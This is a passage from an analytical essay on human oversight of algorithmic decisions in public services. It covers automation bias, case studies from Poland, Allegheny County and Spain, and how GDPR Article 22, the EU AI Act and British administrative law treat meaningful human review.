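The ministry's power to inspect every change is a policy factor. Organisational factors include the caseload, which averaged 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014. In one short-staffed office, interviews took about seven minutes and staff processed 60 to 70 people a day. Interviewing them all would take one counsellor seven to eight hours. Nationally, the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question.

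Professional factors concern how counsellors understand their job. One counsellor was glad she did not "have to take care of" people in profile III, because this left time for clients she thought she could help. Her office saw some people in profile III only twice a year and some in profile II every week, so moving someone up from III to II could create a lot of work. The fixed answers and the on-screen warning are technological factors.

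These groups overlap. Policy required the written justification, the software collected it, and the caseload left little time to write it. A justification that took five minutes to write would nearly double the length of an average interview. The classification helps identify obstacles to oversight, but evidence from one tool in one country is not enough to establish which of them matters most.

### Mistaken scores at a child-welfare hotline

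Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for child-welfare calls in August 2016. Call workers decide whether to investigate, or "screen in", a report of abuse or neglect. The score runs from 1 to 20 and uses records on everyone involved. If the predicted risk that a child will enter care is high enough, the software also displays a mandatory flag, and the call worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

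The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the software displayed wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, used this fault to study how call workers respond to mistaken advice. It compared 12,680 referrals from before the tool was introduced with 10,946 from after, leaving out cases that workers had no choice about investigating.

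Call workers paid attention to the tool. The share of cases they investigated rose from 65 to 77 per cent among those that deserved a mandatory flag and fell from 61 to 49 per cent among the rest.

However, call workers did not follow mistaken scores blindly. Fogliato and colleagues compared cases with the same correct score and found that the odds of an investigation were about 70 per cent higher when the software had displayed too low a score than when the display was accurate. These families also seem to have been at greater risk than their correct scores indicated. Among investigated cases, the odds that the county offered services or reopened an earlier case were about 2.8 times as high for them as for families whose scores were displayed accurately. The workers had apparently recognised the danger from the call or the family's records.

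This is the best field evidence of active vigilance among these cases, but it doesn't show that anyone noticed that a score was wrong. Call workers may instead have given more weight to what the caller told them. The fault also did not occur at random, and neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce it, so the analysis cannot fully separate the effect of a wrong score from the effect of the kind of family that received one. The county's later decisions are also limited evidence, because researchers could observe them only for families that call workers chose to investigate.

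Mistaken flags had a different effect. The software wrongly displayed 41 flags, and call workers investigated these cases more often than similar cases without a flag. The investigations also seemed less likely to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues see a slight tendency towards automation bias here, although neither result met their standard for statistical significance. Call workers may have investigated these cases more often because closing them took an extra step and had to be explained to a supervisor.

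The call workers also kept the racial gap in investigations smaller than the tool alone would have made it. After the county introduced the tool, they investigated 62 per cent of cases involving Black children and 53 per cent of other cases, a gap of nine percentage points, the same as before the tool. If the county had investigated the highest-scoring cases automatically, the gap would have been 15 points. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that call workers followed scores more readily for one group than another, so their finding does not support selective adherence by race.

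Call workers may have done so well because they could still hear the caller's account and look up the correct records, neither of which depended on the faulty score, and because many had done the work before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have never decided a case without a score, would do as well.

Officials elsewhere have also responded differently to recommendations that were too low and those that were too high. Fogliato and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Bushway and colleagues of Maryland judges, who sometimes received sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. The judges became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount those that were mistakenly high.

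### Snow's interviews

Logs do not record why an official followed or rejected a score. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services in Britain and the United States about how they used algorithmic tools. The practitioners worked at four sites with three tools, one that applied fixed rules and two that used AI. Two of the sites had not yet made the tool part of everyday work, so practitioners there described what they expected to do. Each interview lasted about an hour and included three realistic cases.

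Snow adapted the word "artificing" from "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for making a good enough decision from the available facts and intuition. An official who artifices combines an algorithm's output with her own judgement. Snow counted people as artificing if they were willing to reconsider or change a decision because of the tool. Those who said it had no effect on their decisions showed aversion, and those who relied on it entirely showed deference, or automation bias.

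Nine of the 13 people were artificing, five showed aversion and one showed deference. The total is 15 because two people each fell into two categories.

Artificing took several forms. One person treated the tool like an experienced colleague, and others used it to decide which families to contact first. One said she would look again at a case she had decided not to pursue if the tool gave it a score of 20. She was using the tool to check her own decision, whereas in human oversight the official usually checks the tool.

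Artificing is a broader category than active vigilance, because people can be willing to change their minds without having good reasons to. In one case, the tool rated a boy as low risk despite his poor school attendance. The week before, staff had closed an almost identical case in which the child was in fact being abused. Several practitioners said they would therefore treat the boy's case more cautiously. Snow calls this recall bias, meaning that a vivid memory distorts judgement, and concludes that seven of the nine artificers combined expertise with bias.

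That conclusion may be too harsh. A recent missed case is some evidence, though weak, that low scores are unreliable for children like this boy. Snow considered this explanation but preferred her own because the case was meant to provoke emotion and some practitioners described themselves as worried or overly sensitive. She also attributed confirmation bias to a domestic-abuse specialist who considered poor attendance a warning sign. The specialist may have been right, since nobody compared these judgements with what happened to real children.

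Snow's aversion category is also broad. One practitioner had gone to a school to discuss a child the tool rated as high risk and learned that the child had died. Distrusting the tool's data seems sensible after that experience. Nobody had shown the practitioners in this category that the tools outperformed them, so they do not clearly meet the stricter definition of algorithm aversion.

The one interviewee who showed deference had said that warning flags would not determine her decision. But when Snow described a child with five flags about whom the interviewee's own contact had raised no concerns, she said she would investigate immediately. Snow suspects that the interviewee was avoiding risk rather than trusting the tool. No interviewee closed a case against their own judgement because the score was low, which would have been much clearer evidence of automation bias.

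### Five conditions

Snow identified five conditions that tended to separate artificing from aversion:

| Condition | Artificing | Aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the tool | Knew its main data sources and limits | Knew little about it, or misunderstood it |
| View of human judgement | Saw its limits and biases | Considered it superior |
| Value of the tool | Thought it helped them do a better job | Saw little benefit |
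| Opportunity to modify it | Could suggest improvements | Felt that feedback changed nothing |
| Match with expectations | Usually found that it confirmed their views | Had seen scores that made no sense to them |

People who had received the same training on the same tool understood it to very different degrees. Some who rejected the two AI tools thought the tools could not use case notes, although both did.

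The most convincing example concerns the opportunity to modify a tool. Two practitioners used the same rule-based tool and knew its main weakness, which was that its data were often out of date. One had complained repeatedly without result, and ignored the tool. The other, whose employer had given her a way to address the problem through a trial to improve the data, kept using the tool. She also alerted partner organisations two weeks before meetings so that they could gather current information about the children it had prioritised.

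As Snow acknowledges, the fifth condition is a poor reason to use a tool, because an official who follows only the scores she expects will learn little from them. Selten and colleagues found a similar pattern among Dutch police officers, who trusted recommendations more when they matched the officers' professional judgement.

Snow cannot establish from 13 interviews that any condition causes artificing. Causation could also run the other way, since people who use a tool regularly have more chances to understand it and find it valuable. She found no link with age, experience or attitudes to technology, but she could easily have missed one in such a small group.

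### Why interviews and logs may disagree

Snow found one case of deference among 13 people, while officials in the Polish log accepted more than 99 per cent of results. Both findings could be accurate even if the two groups of officials behaved the same way.

Polish counsellors changed only 0.58 per cent of profiles, but 49.3 per cent of the counsellors had changed at least one. About half could therefore have truthfully told an interviewer that they sometimes overrode the algorithm. If each counsellor had profiled 234 people once, those who ever made a change would have averaged about three changes. Snow's definition of artificing requires only a willingness to reconsider, so it could include an official who accepts nearly every result. Researchers can use interviews to learn what officials are prepared to do, but they need logs to measure how often officials do it.

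People may also describe themselves too favourably. One practitioner told Snow that her managers had instructed staff not to base decisions solely on the tool, so anyone who admitted deferring to it would have been admitting to breaking a rule. The woman who responded to the five flags may have believed her earlier answer, since people do not always know how they will react to a particular case.

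Logs have different gaps. The Polish log omitted the choices counsellors made when they entered answers. Like override rates in general, it also cannot show whether counsellors agreed with a decision or were indifferent to it. The Allegheny study avoided some of these problems by comparing decisions before and after the tool was introduced and by using cases in which the score was wrong. A researcher who also sat with call workers could find out whether they had noticed the wrong scores.

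### Blame and paperwork in Spain

Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that Spanish officials follow algorithms partly to protect themselves. He discusses VioGén, which police use to assess the danger to victims of domestic violence, and RisCanvi, which the Catalan prison service uses to assess prisoners. An official who contradicts such a system has to justify her decision in detailed reports. If she grants a prisoner leave against the system's assessment and the prisoner commits a crime, she takes the blame for ignoring an official calculation. If she follows the system and it is wrong, her superiors can treat the result as a failure of the protocol.

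This argument can be written as a simple rule. Let *q* be the official's own estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, *A* the blame for accepting a wrong output, *R* the blame for overriding a correct one, and *w* the cost of the paperwork. Overriding is better for her personally only if:

*q* × *A* > *w* + (1 − *q*) × *R*

Suppose *A* is 1, *R* is 10 and *w* is 0.5. She would need to be more than 95 per cent sure that the system was wrong for overriding it to be worth the risk to her. If both mistakes brought 10 units of blame, she would need to be only about 53 per cent sure. The same person, with the same knowledge and the same trust in the system, could therefore look passive in one office and independent in another.

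Oversight also depends on whether an error makes a score too low or too high. Officials who protect people from violence have more to fear from lowering a risk rating than from raising it, so they may question low scores and follow high ones. That would fit the case of the woman with the five flags, and perhaps the call workers who went against low scores but tended to follow mistaken flags. General caution does not fully explain the Allegheny results, though, because the overall share of cases that call workers investigated fell from 63 to 57 per cent after the tool was introduced.

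The Spanish evidence is weaker than the argument. Martínez Cristóbal relies on laws, audits and earlier research, and did not observe officials deciding cases. He reports that workers in the public and private sectors accept algorithmic recommendations 70 to 90 per cent of the time, even when these are plainly wrong, but he cites only "Vorlux AI 2024", and the figure is not specific to VioGén or RisCanvi. A 2024 audit of RisCanvi that he cites found high rates of false positives and false negatives. Those errors make careful oversight more important, but they do not establish that prison staff fail to provide it.

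### Behaviour that looks like a personal trait

| Officials | Power to depart from the output | Evidence | Closest response category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job counsellors | Could change the profile, with a written justification | Log, interviews and documents | Passive acceptance in the log, but with hidden workarounds |
| Allegheny call workers | Free to decide, but closing a flagged case needed approval | Decisions before and after the tool, including mistaken scores | Active vigilance, with possible automation bias on flagged cases |
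| Children's services staff | Used the tool alongside their own judgement | 13 interviews with invented cases | Mostly artificing, some aversion |
| Spanish police and prison staff | Could depart from it, but at a personal cost | Laws, audits and earlier research | Not established |

Many of the Polish counsellors were critical of the algorithm, but they had only a few minutes for each person and had to write an explanation for the ministry whenever they openly disagreed with it. Their low override rate alone therefore doesn't show that they were lazy or trusted computers too much, and training them to be more sceptical would probably have changed little.

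Targets can have similar effects. Swiss caseworkers in Arni and Körtner's trial favoured people predicted to do well, apparently to protect their own reputations. Polish offices that earned bonuses for placing people in work also favoured the most promising clients. Many of these staff might have behaved differently under another target, even though an observer might call both groups biased against people with poor prospects.

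Differences between workplaces can look like bias in individuals. Fogliato and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Albright of judges who received risk scores for defendants. The racial gap in jail rates widened partly because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely, and partly because individual judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. Selective adherence can explain only the second cause, since the first could widen the overall gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike.

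Personal differences still matter, as the two practitioners with the same out-of-date tool suggest, although their employer had responded differently to each of them. Comparing an office before and after it adopts a system will not settle the question, because several causes change at once. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in welfare services, points out that new systems often bring changes in tasks and responsibilities.

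To address these problems, Green (2021) would require agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using it, produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain democratic approval. Under this rule, the Polish ministry would have needed to show that counsellors could catch wrong profiles in interviews of about five minutes.

An office that already uses an algorithm could run its own trial. For a month, it could stop requiring written justification for overrides in a random half of its cases and change nothing else. If the same officers overrode more results in that half, the requirement must have been discouraging overrides. A senior colleague could then recheck a sample of decisions from both halves to see whether the additional overrides corrected mistakes or introduced new ones.

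## What the law asks of the overseer

A benefits office can require an officer to click on every case and then say that a human made each decision. Whether that is true in law depends on what the officer did before clicking. European data protection law, the EU's AI Act and British administrative law all distinguish real oversight from token oversight, but none specifies how many errors an overseer must catch.

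### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping someone's housing benefit plainly has such effects, so the officer's case depends on whether the decision was solely automated. If her review counts as real involvement, Article 22 does not apply. If it is a formality, the office has made an automated decision and needs one of the exceptions, such as the person's consent.

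If the article is read literally, a single click would be enough to avoid it. European data protection authorities have therefore issued guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the reviewer must be competent and consider all the relevant data. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, builds on this guidance.

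The EU's Court of Justice also looked beyond formal powers in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) interprets the court's test as whether the automated result was decisive for the final decision, in that case whether to grant a loan. On this reading, a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. A benefits office that trains its officers and gives them a working reject button could therefore still fall under Article 22 if they nearly always follow the system's proposals simply because the system made them.

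Dutch authorities rely heavily on this distinction. According to a parliamentary answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house, public bodies may select risky cases automatically without a specific law if they use the selection only to decide whether to make inquiries, and if consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. Under the advice behind that answer, from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), they must also examine the risk of discrimination beforehand and periodically afterwards. In the childcare benefits scandal, staff checked the flagged claims by hand, so a manual check alone offers little protection.

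### What the Dutch regulator looks for

The Dutch regulator's consultation document of March 2025 groups the conditions for meaningful intervention under four headings: human, technology and design, process, and governance. A reviewer should be able to use information that the algorithm lacks. She might see that a misplaced comma explains a suspiciously large sum, or that an address is missing because it is protected. Design matters because a red risk score can suggest guilt, and a label such as "potential fraudster" can bias how she reads the rest of the case.

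Process covers time, workload and authority. In one example, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has told him how to correct the error. Governance covers training, testing and responsibility for the result.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also suggests ways to test reviewers. An organisation can count how often they reject outputs, as a starting point for further investigation. It can plant misleading data or outputs, which the regulator calls mystery shopping, and see whether reviewers notice. It can have them decide some cases without the algorithm. It can also mix randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm selected, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone they see is suspect. The regulator sets no pass mark for these tests, and it warns that monitoring can make staff less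 willing to question the algorithm openly.

According to the regulator's summary, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), several respondents asked about the document's legal status. Others raised selective adherence. Some warned that reviewers could take the blame for choices made higher up, so that their presence makes a system look legitimate while nobody is accountable for it.

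An overseer can sometimes intervene meaningfully even if nobody can explain the algorithm in terms people understand, although some respondents thought this impossible. The benefits officer can see that an employer's letter contradicts a proposal without knowing how the system produced it, but she will find it harder to guess where else the system might fail.

The regulator published its final guidance in July 2025. In a press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), it acknowledged that the guidance leaves open when an outcome counts as a "decision" and when it affects someone significantly.

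### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the organisations that develop high-risk AI systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely automatically or too much on a system's output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

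These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the obligations that now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in credit scoring and recruitment. The same date should apply to the benefits office if its system counts as AI under the Act. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

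### What a duty of awareness can require

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They argue that it places the duty to address this bias only on providers, who control the interface and the instructions. Deployers control workload, training and working conditions, which also affect the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think that Article 26(2), read together with Article 14, obliges deployers to act on the causes they control. They call this reading plausible, but it is not certain because Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias.

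Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, providers must make automation bias less likely. On their reading, adding a paragraph about the bias to the manual is not enough. A court could reasonably accept such a paragraph, since "remain aware" is weak wording, but that reading would achieve little. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, participants who were warned about errors checked somewhat more but did not make significantly better choices.

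A breach would be hard to prove on either reading. A single decision rarely reveals a bias, and re-enacting the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the conditions of oversight, for instance by checking how quickly staff made decisions.

Courts would also need to know what the unbiased decision would have been. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues, a provider considers its hiring system unfair if it selects a minority group at less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interviews, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. Inviting one more woman would close the gap, so an overseer might reasonably see no unfairness. The overseer is also not bound by the provider's threshold, because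 she has to consider discrimination law.

Because the Act mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, providers may design systems that encourage people to reject proposals too often. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have preferred mistaken rejections because these leave power with humans. That preference suits a system that proposes stopping payments, where a mistaken rejection usually costs the office money. It would hurt claimants if the system proposed starting payments.

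The duties also apply only to systems that count as high-risk. A provider can decide for itself that a system on the Act's high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. The system may still influence people even if its provider did not intend it to.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to current research on automation bias. They think the best standard might be to test each oversight arrangement experimentally, but doubt that legislators would require such costly testing.

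### Fettering discretion in British law

Under British law, an official with a legal discretion must exercise it herself, with an open mind. She unlawfully "fetters" that discretion if she commits herself in advance to following a policy or someone else's view.

*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) cites the 1970 case *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (unrelated to the Israeli targeting system called Lavender). The housing minister refused a company permission to dig gravel from good farmland because his policy was not to release such land if the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. An officer who accepts every proposal because the computer made it is in much the same position.

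*Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for public bodies, applies the rule to algorithms and adds a related rule against delegating discretion to outsiders without legal permission. It concludes that unthinking reliance on an algorithm "probably" breaches these principles. The caution is justified because, according to Kazim and Tomlinson, no court had applied the principles to automation bias as of 2023. The housing minister had also stated his policy in his decision letter, whereas an officer who clicks without thinking leaves no such evidence.

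The rule applies only where an official has discretion. If regulations settle whether back pay counts as income, the officer has to establish a fact, and fettering may be the wrong complaint. The claimant could argue instead that she ignored a relevant consideration or failed to make proper inquiries. Kazim and Tomlinson note that a claimant may be able to win on the first ground without proving automation bias. He would only need to show that the officer did not consider something she should have, such as the employer's letter.

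Challenging a whole system is harder. Suppose every claim flagged as high-risk is refused. The flags might be right, or staff might have become too dependent on them. A court would need detailed data on decisions to tell the difference, and the government might not collect or publish such data.

The 2024 guide found little research to help public bodies with this. Its team searched 514 records, selected 35 systematic reviews of AI in government and found surprisingly little in them about automation bias. Most dealt with practical problems, such as skills and budgets, or ethical ones, such as fairness and transparency. The team also examined six other countries and found that automation bias had not become a major legal concern in any of them.

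One of the guide's recommendations could create its own legal problem. Zerilli and colleagues would effectively bar people from interfering with a machine that clearly outperforms them. This might improve accuracy, but an official who cannot depart from the machine's output can hardly exercise discretion. The advice seems safe only for parts of a task that involve no discretion, such as matching payroll records.

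### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022) gives the most thorough criticism of these laws in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance, and found three approaches to oversight.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | A nominal human role is enough to avoid the restriction |
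| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Allegheny County's documents on its child-welfare score | People tend to override in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | Nobody defines it, and its usual components do not reliably help |

Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which has raised detention rates. Policies that call for "meaningful" input usually require overseers to be able to disagree, to understand the algorithm and to weigh all the relevant information. But many overseers are already free to disagree, explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs, and automation bias persists after training.

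Green also argues that human oversight policies do harm by making poor algorithms seem acceptable. In a 2016 case, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing if they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a sentence is useless, because a score can only improve sentences by changing some of them.

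Human oversight can also shift blame downwards. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why using one is appropriate. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion, but an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot.

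An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would first have to show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. Green would start with laypeople, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then test practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency used the algorithm. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council must already approve surveillance technology through a similar procedure.

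### The case for keeping the overseer

Green's evidence shows that people often oversee algorithms badly, but not that overseers are useless. A fair test compares an algorithm that has an overseer with the same algorithm without one. If five proposals in every hundred are wrong, an officer who catches two of them and mistakenly overrides one good proposal raises accuracy from 95 to 96 per cent, even though she misses most of the errors. Green notes that Allegheny's call workers were able to override many mistaken scores. His proposal also allows overseers wherever an agency can show that they help.

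Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, gives the best constructive reply. He accepts that overseers are unreliable and, like Green, looks to institutions for a remedy. But he would keep overseers and design their jobs on the assumption that they will sometimes fail, much as democracies limit the power of officials they do not fully trust.

Laux distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision as it is made from those who review it afterwards. He proposes six principles for both: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency. In the benefits office, officers might have to give reasons and change posts from time to time, while a separate team rechecked some of their decisions. Laux draws these principles from democratic theory and does not test whether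 applying them helps overseers catch more errors.

Laux does not fully answer Green's point about legitimacy, since even a perfect overseer cannot make an unjust system just. This is a serious objection to a facial recognition system that many residents oppose. It matters less for a system that compares payroll records, as long as the benefit rules are fair. A careful agency could use both Green's approval process and Laux's safeguards.

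The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes a similar middle position. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats oversight as one safeguard among several and lists 12 mistaken assumptions about it. Two concern technology, including the belief that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven concern how people and systems interact, including the beliefs that explanations improve oversight and that overseers can make up for a poor system. The other three are that overseers know what to do, can do it and have the right intentions.

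To illustrate the last of these, the EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many skipped proper review to meet volume targets. Their managers' priorities probably mattered more than any bad intentions among the staff.

A decision can still be automated when a human supervises the system. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to presume that the system is operating autonomously and to apply effective oversight. The paper offers no legal interpretation, so this presumption binds no one. If courts adopted it, a deployer would have to prove that its oversight was real, which seems fair because the deployer, not the claimant, holds the logs.

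### Standards that an office could test

| Legal standard | Possible test | What the test would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement is more than a token gesture | Planted errors, with a count of false alarms | How many errors she must catch |
| The output does not decide the case (SCHUFA) | Identical files with randomly varied proposals | How much influence is too much |
| The overseer considers all relevant data | Planted contradictions in the records, and logs of which records she opens | Whether she considered a particular letter |
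| The overseer has authority (Article 26(2)) | A trial that removes obstacles to overriding | Whether she felt free to override in a particular case |
| The overseer is competent (Article 26(2)) | Sensitivity on cases with known answers | What level is enough |
| The overseer remains aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Error detection with and without the provider's measures | What she was thinking |
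| The official has not fettered her discretion | Whether her decisions respond to relevant facts that the system ignores | Her reasons for a single decision |

The table omits the override rate because an overseer who overrides decisions at random can have the same rate as a vigilant one. Green reports that European and British guidance nevertheless treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often, a test that a vigilant officer with a very accurate system would fail.

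Planted errors are better for exposing token oversight than for certifying good oversight. If an officer misses all 20 planted errors, the office can be about 95 per cent confident that she catches fewer than 14 per cent of errors like them. If she catches 14 of the 20, her true rate could be from about 48 to 85 per cent. A court might accept even 48 per cent as evidence that her involvement was real, but the law does not specify that this rate is enough.

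Some of the values behind the law have no such test. The Dutch regulator wants human insight partly because it may protect human dignity, which no error rate measures.

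## Where the categories overlap

Many of the categories overlap, and an office that chooses the wrong one may also choose the wrong remedy. Suppose two benefits officers each accept the proposal to stop the payment of the man with the back pay. One never opens his file, and the other reads the letter from his former employer but misjudges it. The log records the same button press for both.

### Complacency and automation bias

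Complacency is a failure of attention, while automation bias can also be a failure of inference, in which the overseer has the evidence but draws the wrong conclusion from it. In the weak form of automation bias, however, the overseer never consults the contrary evidence, and Jovchevski and colleagues concede in a footnote that this form overlaps with complacency.

The terms still describe different things. Complacency is a way of monitoring many cases, and an officer can be complacent for a month without making a mistake. Weak bias requires a particular case in which evidence within reach contradicted the system. An officer who sensibly reads one routine claim in 20 will occasionally miss a letter that contradicts the system in one of the others. That fits the wording of weak bias, although she has not been complacent. Jovchevski and colleagues avoid part of this problem by excluding evidence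 that the user could reach only with unreasonable effort. In most of the remaining cases, weak bias is complacency that has caused an error, so an office can usually treat them as one problem.

To separate attention from inference, researchers need to know what a person opened and what she took in. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded both in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They asked 88 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the students could check each diagnosis by clicking on instrument readings, which stayed visible for ten seconds. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the team stopped the simulation and asked what the student had looked at and what the readings had been.

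Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and that student could not give a clear reason.

Only that student clearly showed the strong form of automation bias. The four who looked at the readings without taking anything in fit neither form well. Their memories may be misleading, because someone who has just accepted a diagnosis may remember the readings as agreeing with it. However, an earlier experiment by the same team, which did not rely on memory, also suggests that people can look at evidence without registering it. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had spent longer on readings that contradicted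 it, while those who looked at such readings and missed the error had not slowed down. Moving the employer's letter to the front of the file might help an officer who never opens it, but it would do little for a colleague who reads the letter and defers to the computer.

Eleven mistakes are too few to show how common the strong form is. Jovchevski and colleagues find further examples in the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach's team, in which experts abandoned their own estimates for contradictory AI advice in 67 of 560 cases. This improved the answer in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. But the experts had made their estimates two weeks earlier, so they may not have had those estimates in mind when they saw the AI's figure.

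A sceptic could also argue that experts who are unsure of themselves are right to defer. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that good calibration depends on how reliable the system is, not on how confident the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who is unsure about an applicant with an irregular income and defers to a scoring system, although he knows that its data include too few people like her. The reply works well in this case because he knows of a specific weakness in the system. But deferring seems reasonable for an unsure officer who knows of no such weakness, even if the system turns out to be wrong.

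They also cite a 2024 trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, which is better evidence that people knowingly set their own judgement aside. Players first used a partner's record to judge whether he would cooperate. Among those who thought he very probably would not, 6 per cent cooperated without advice and 44 per cent cooperated when given advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

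### Loafing and justified reliance

A sensible manager might want an officer to accept 300 changes of address in an afternoon without opening a file, even though from the outside this looks like what Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues call algorithmic loafing.

By the rule for worthwhile checks, the officer can reasonably accept an output unread when *e* < *c* ÷ (*d* × *H*), where *e* is the error rate, *c* the cost of a check, *d* the share of errors that checks correct, and *H* the average harm from an uncorrected error. If a check costs £5 and corrects four errors in five, the break-even error rate is 31 per cent for a mistake that does £20 of harm. For a wrongly stopped payment that does £2,000 of harm, it is 0.31 per cent, or one case in 320. If the system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, it is therefore reasonable for the officer to skip checking the small cases but not the large ones.

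The result depends on whose losses the office counts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review becomes rational, even for someone who means to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. If a claimant's loss of £2,000 causes the officer only £20 worth of embarrassment, her own break-even rate is 31 per cent. Her behaviour is rational for her but not justified, because the claimant bears nearly all of the harm.

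The officer also needs good grounds for thinking that errors are rare. Someone would have to check about 960 proposals and find no errors to be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below one in 320, assuming they recognise every error. An officer who stops reading after 20 good proposals is only guessing that errors are rare, even if the system later turns out to be excellent.

*Counting the Bandages* extends this reasoning to people who can choose how long to check. In its main example, a reviewer needs an average of five minutes to find an error that is present, a repair takes ten minutes, and a missed error counts as a loss of 600 minutes. Checking is worthwhile if the system's error rate is above a break-even rate of about 0.85 per cent, which is 5 ÷ (600 − 10). The paper calculates the best checking time as the average search time multiplied by the natural logarithm of the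 ratio of the system's error rate to the break-even rate. If the system's error rate falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the best checking time falls from about 12 minutes to about four.

A manager who timed reviews might call it loafing when a reviewer spends less time on each case after the automated system improves. In the model, however, a reviewer who knows the system's true error rate misses errors in 0.85 per cent of all cases both before and after the improvement, while one who relaxes too far misses them in a larger share. Counting missed errors therefore distinguishes the two reviewers better than timing them does, although the first reviewer's share stays exactly constant only under the model's assumptions about how people find errors.

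In the same model, trusting the system too much loses more time than it saves. If the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the reviewer believes the figure is 1 per cent, she appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but dealing with the extra errors leaves a net loss of 33.5 minutes across everyone involved. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes, so an overseer who is unsure of the rate should err on the side of checking.

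*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied a similar standard to data from a flight simulation. It calculated how participants could best divide their attention and compared this with what they did. Those who worked with constantly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently but became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient, so their failure to detect problems does not prove that they were complacent.

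An office could also change one condition at a time. If officers read more files after learning that errors have become more common or more harmful to claimants, they are responding to risk. If they read more only when their manager can see who opened which files, loafing is the more likely explanation.

### Vigilance and aversion

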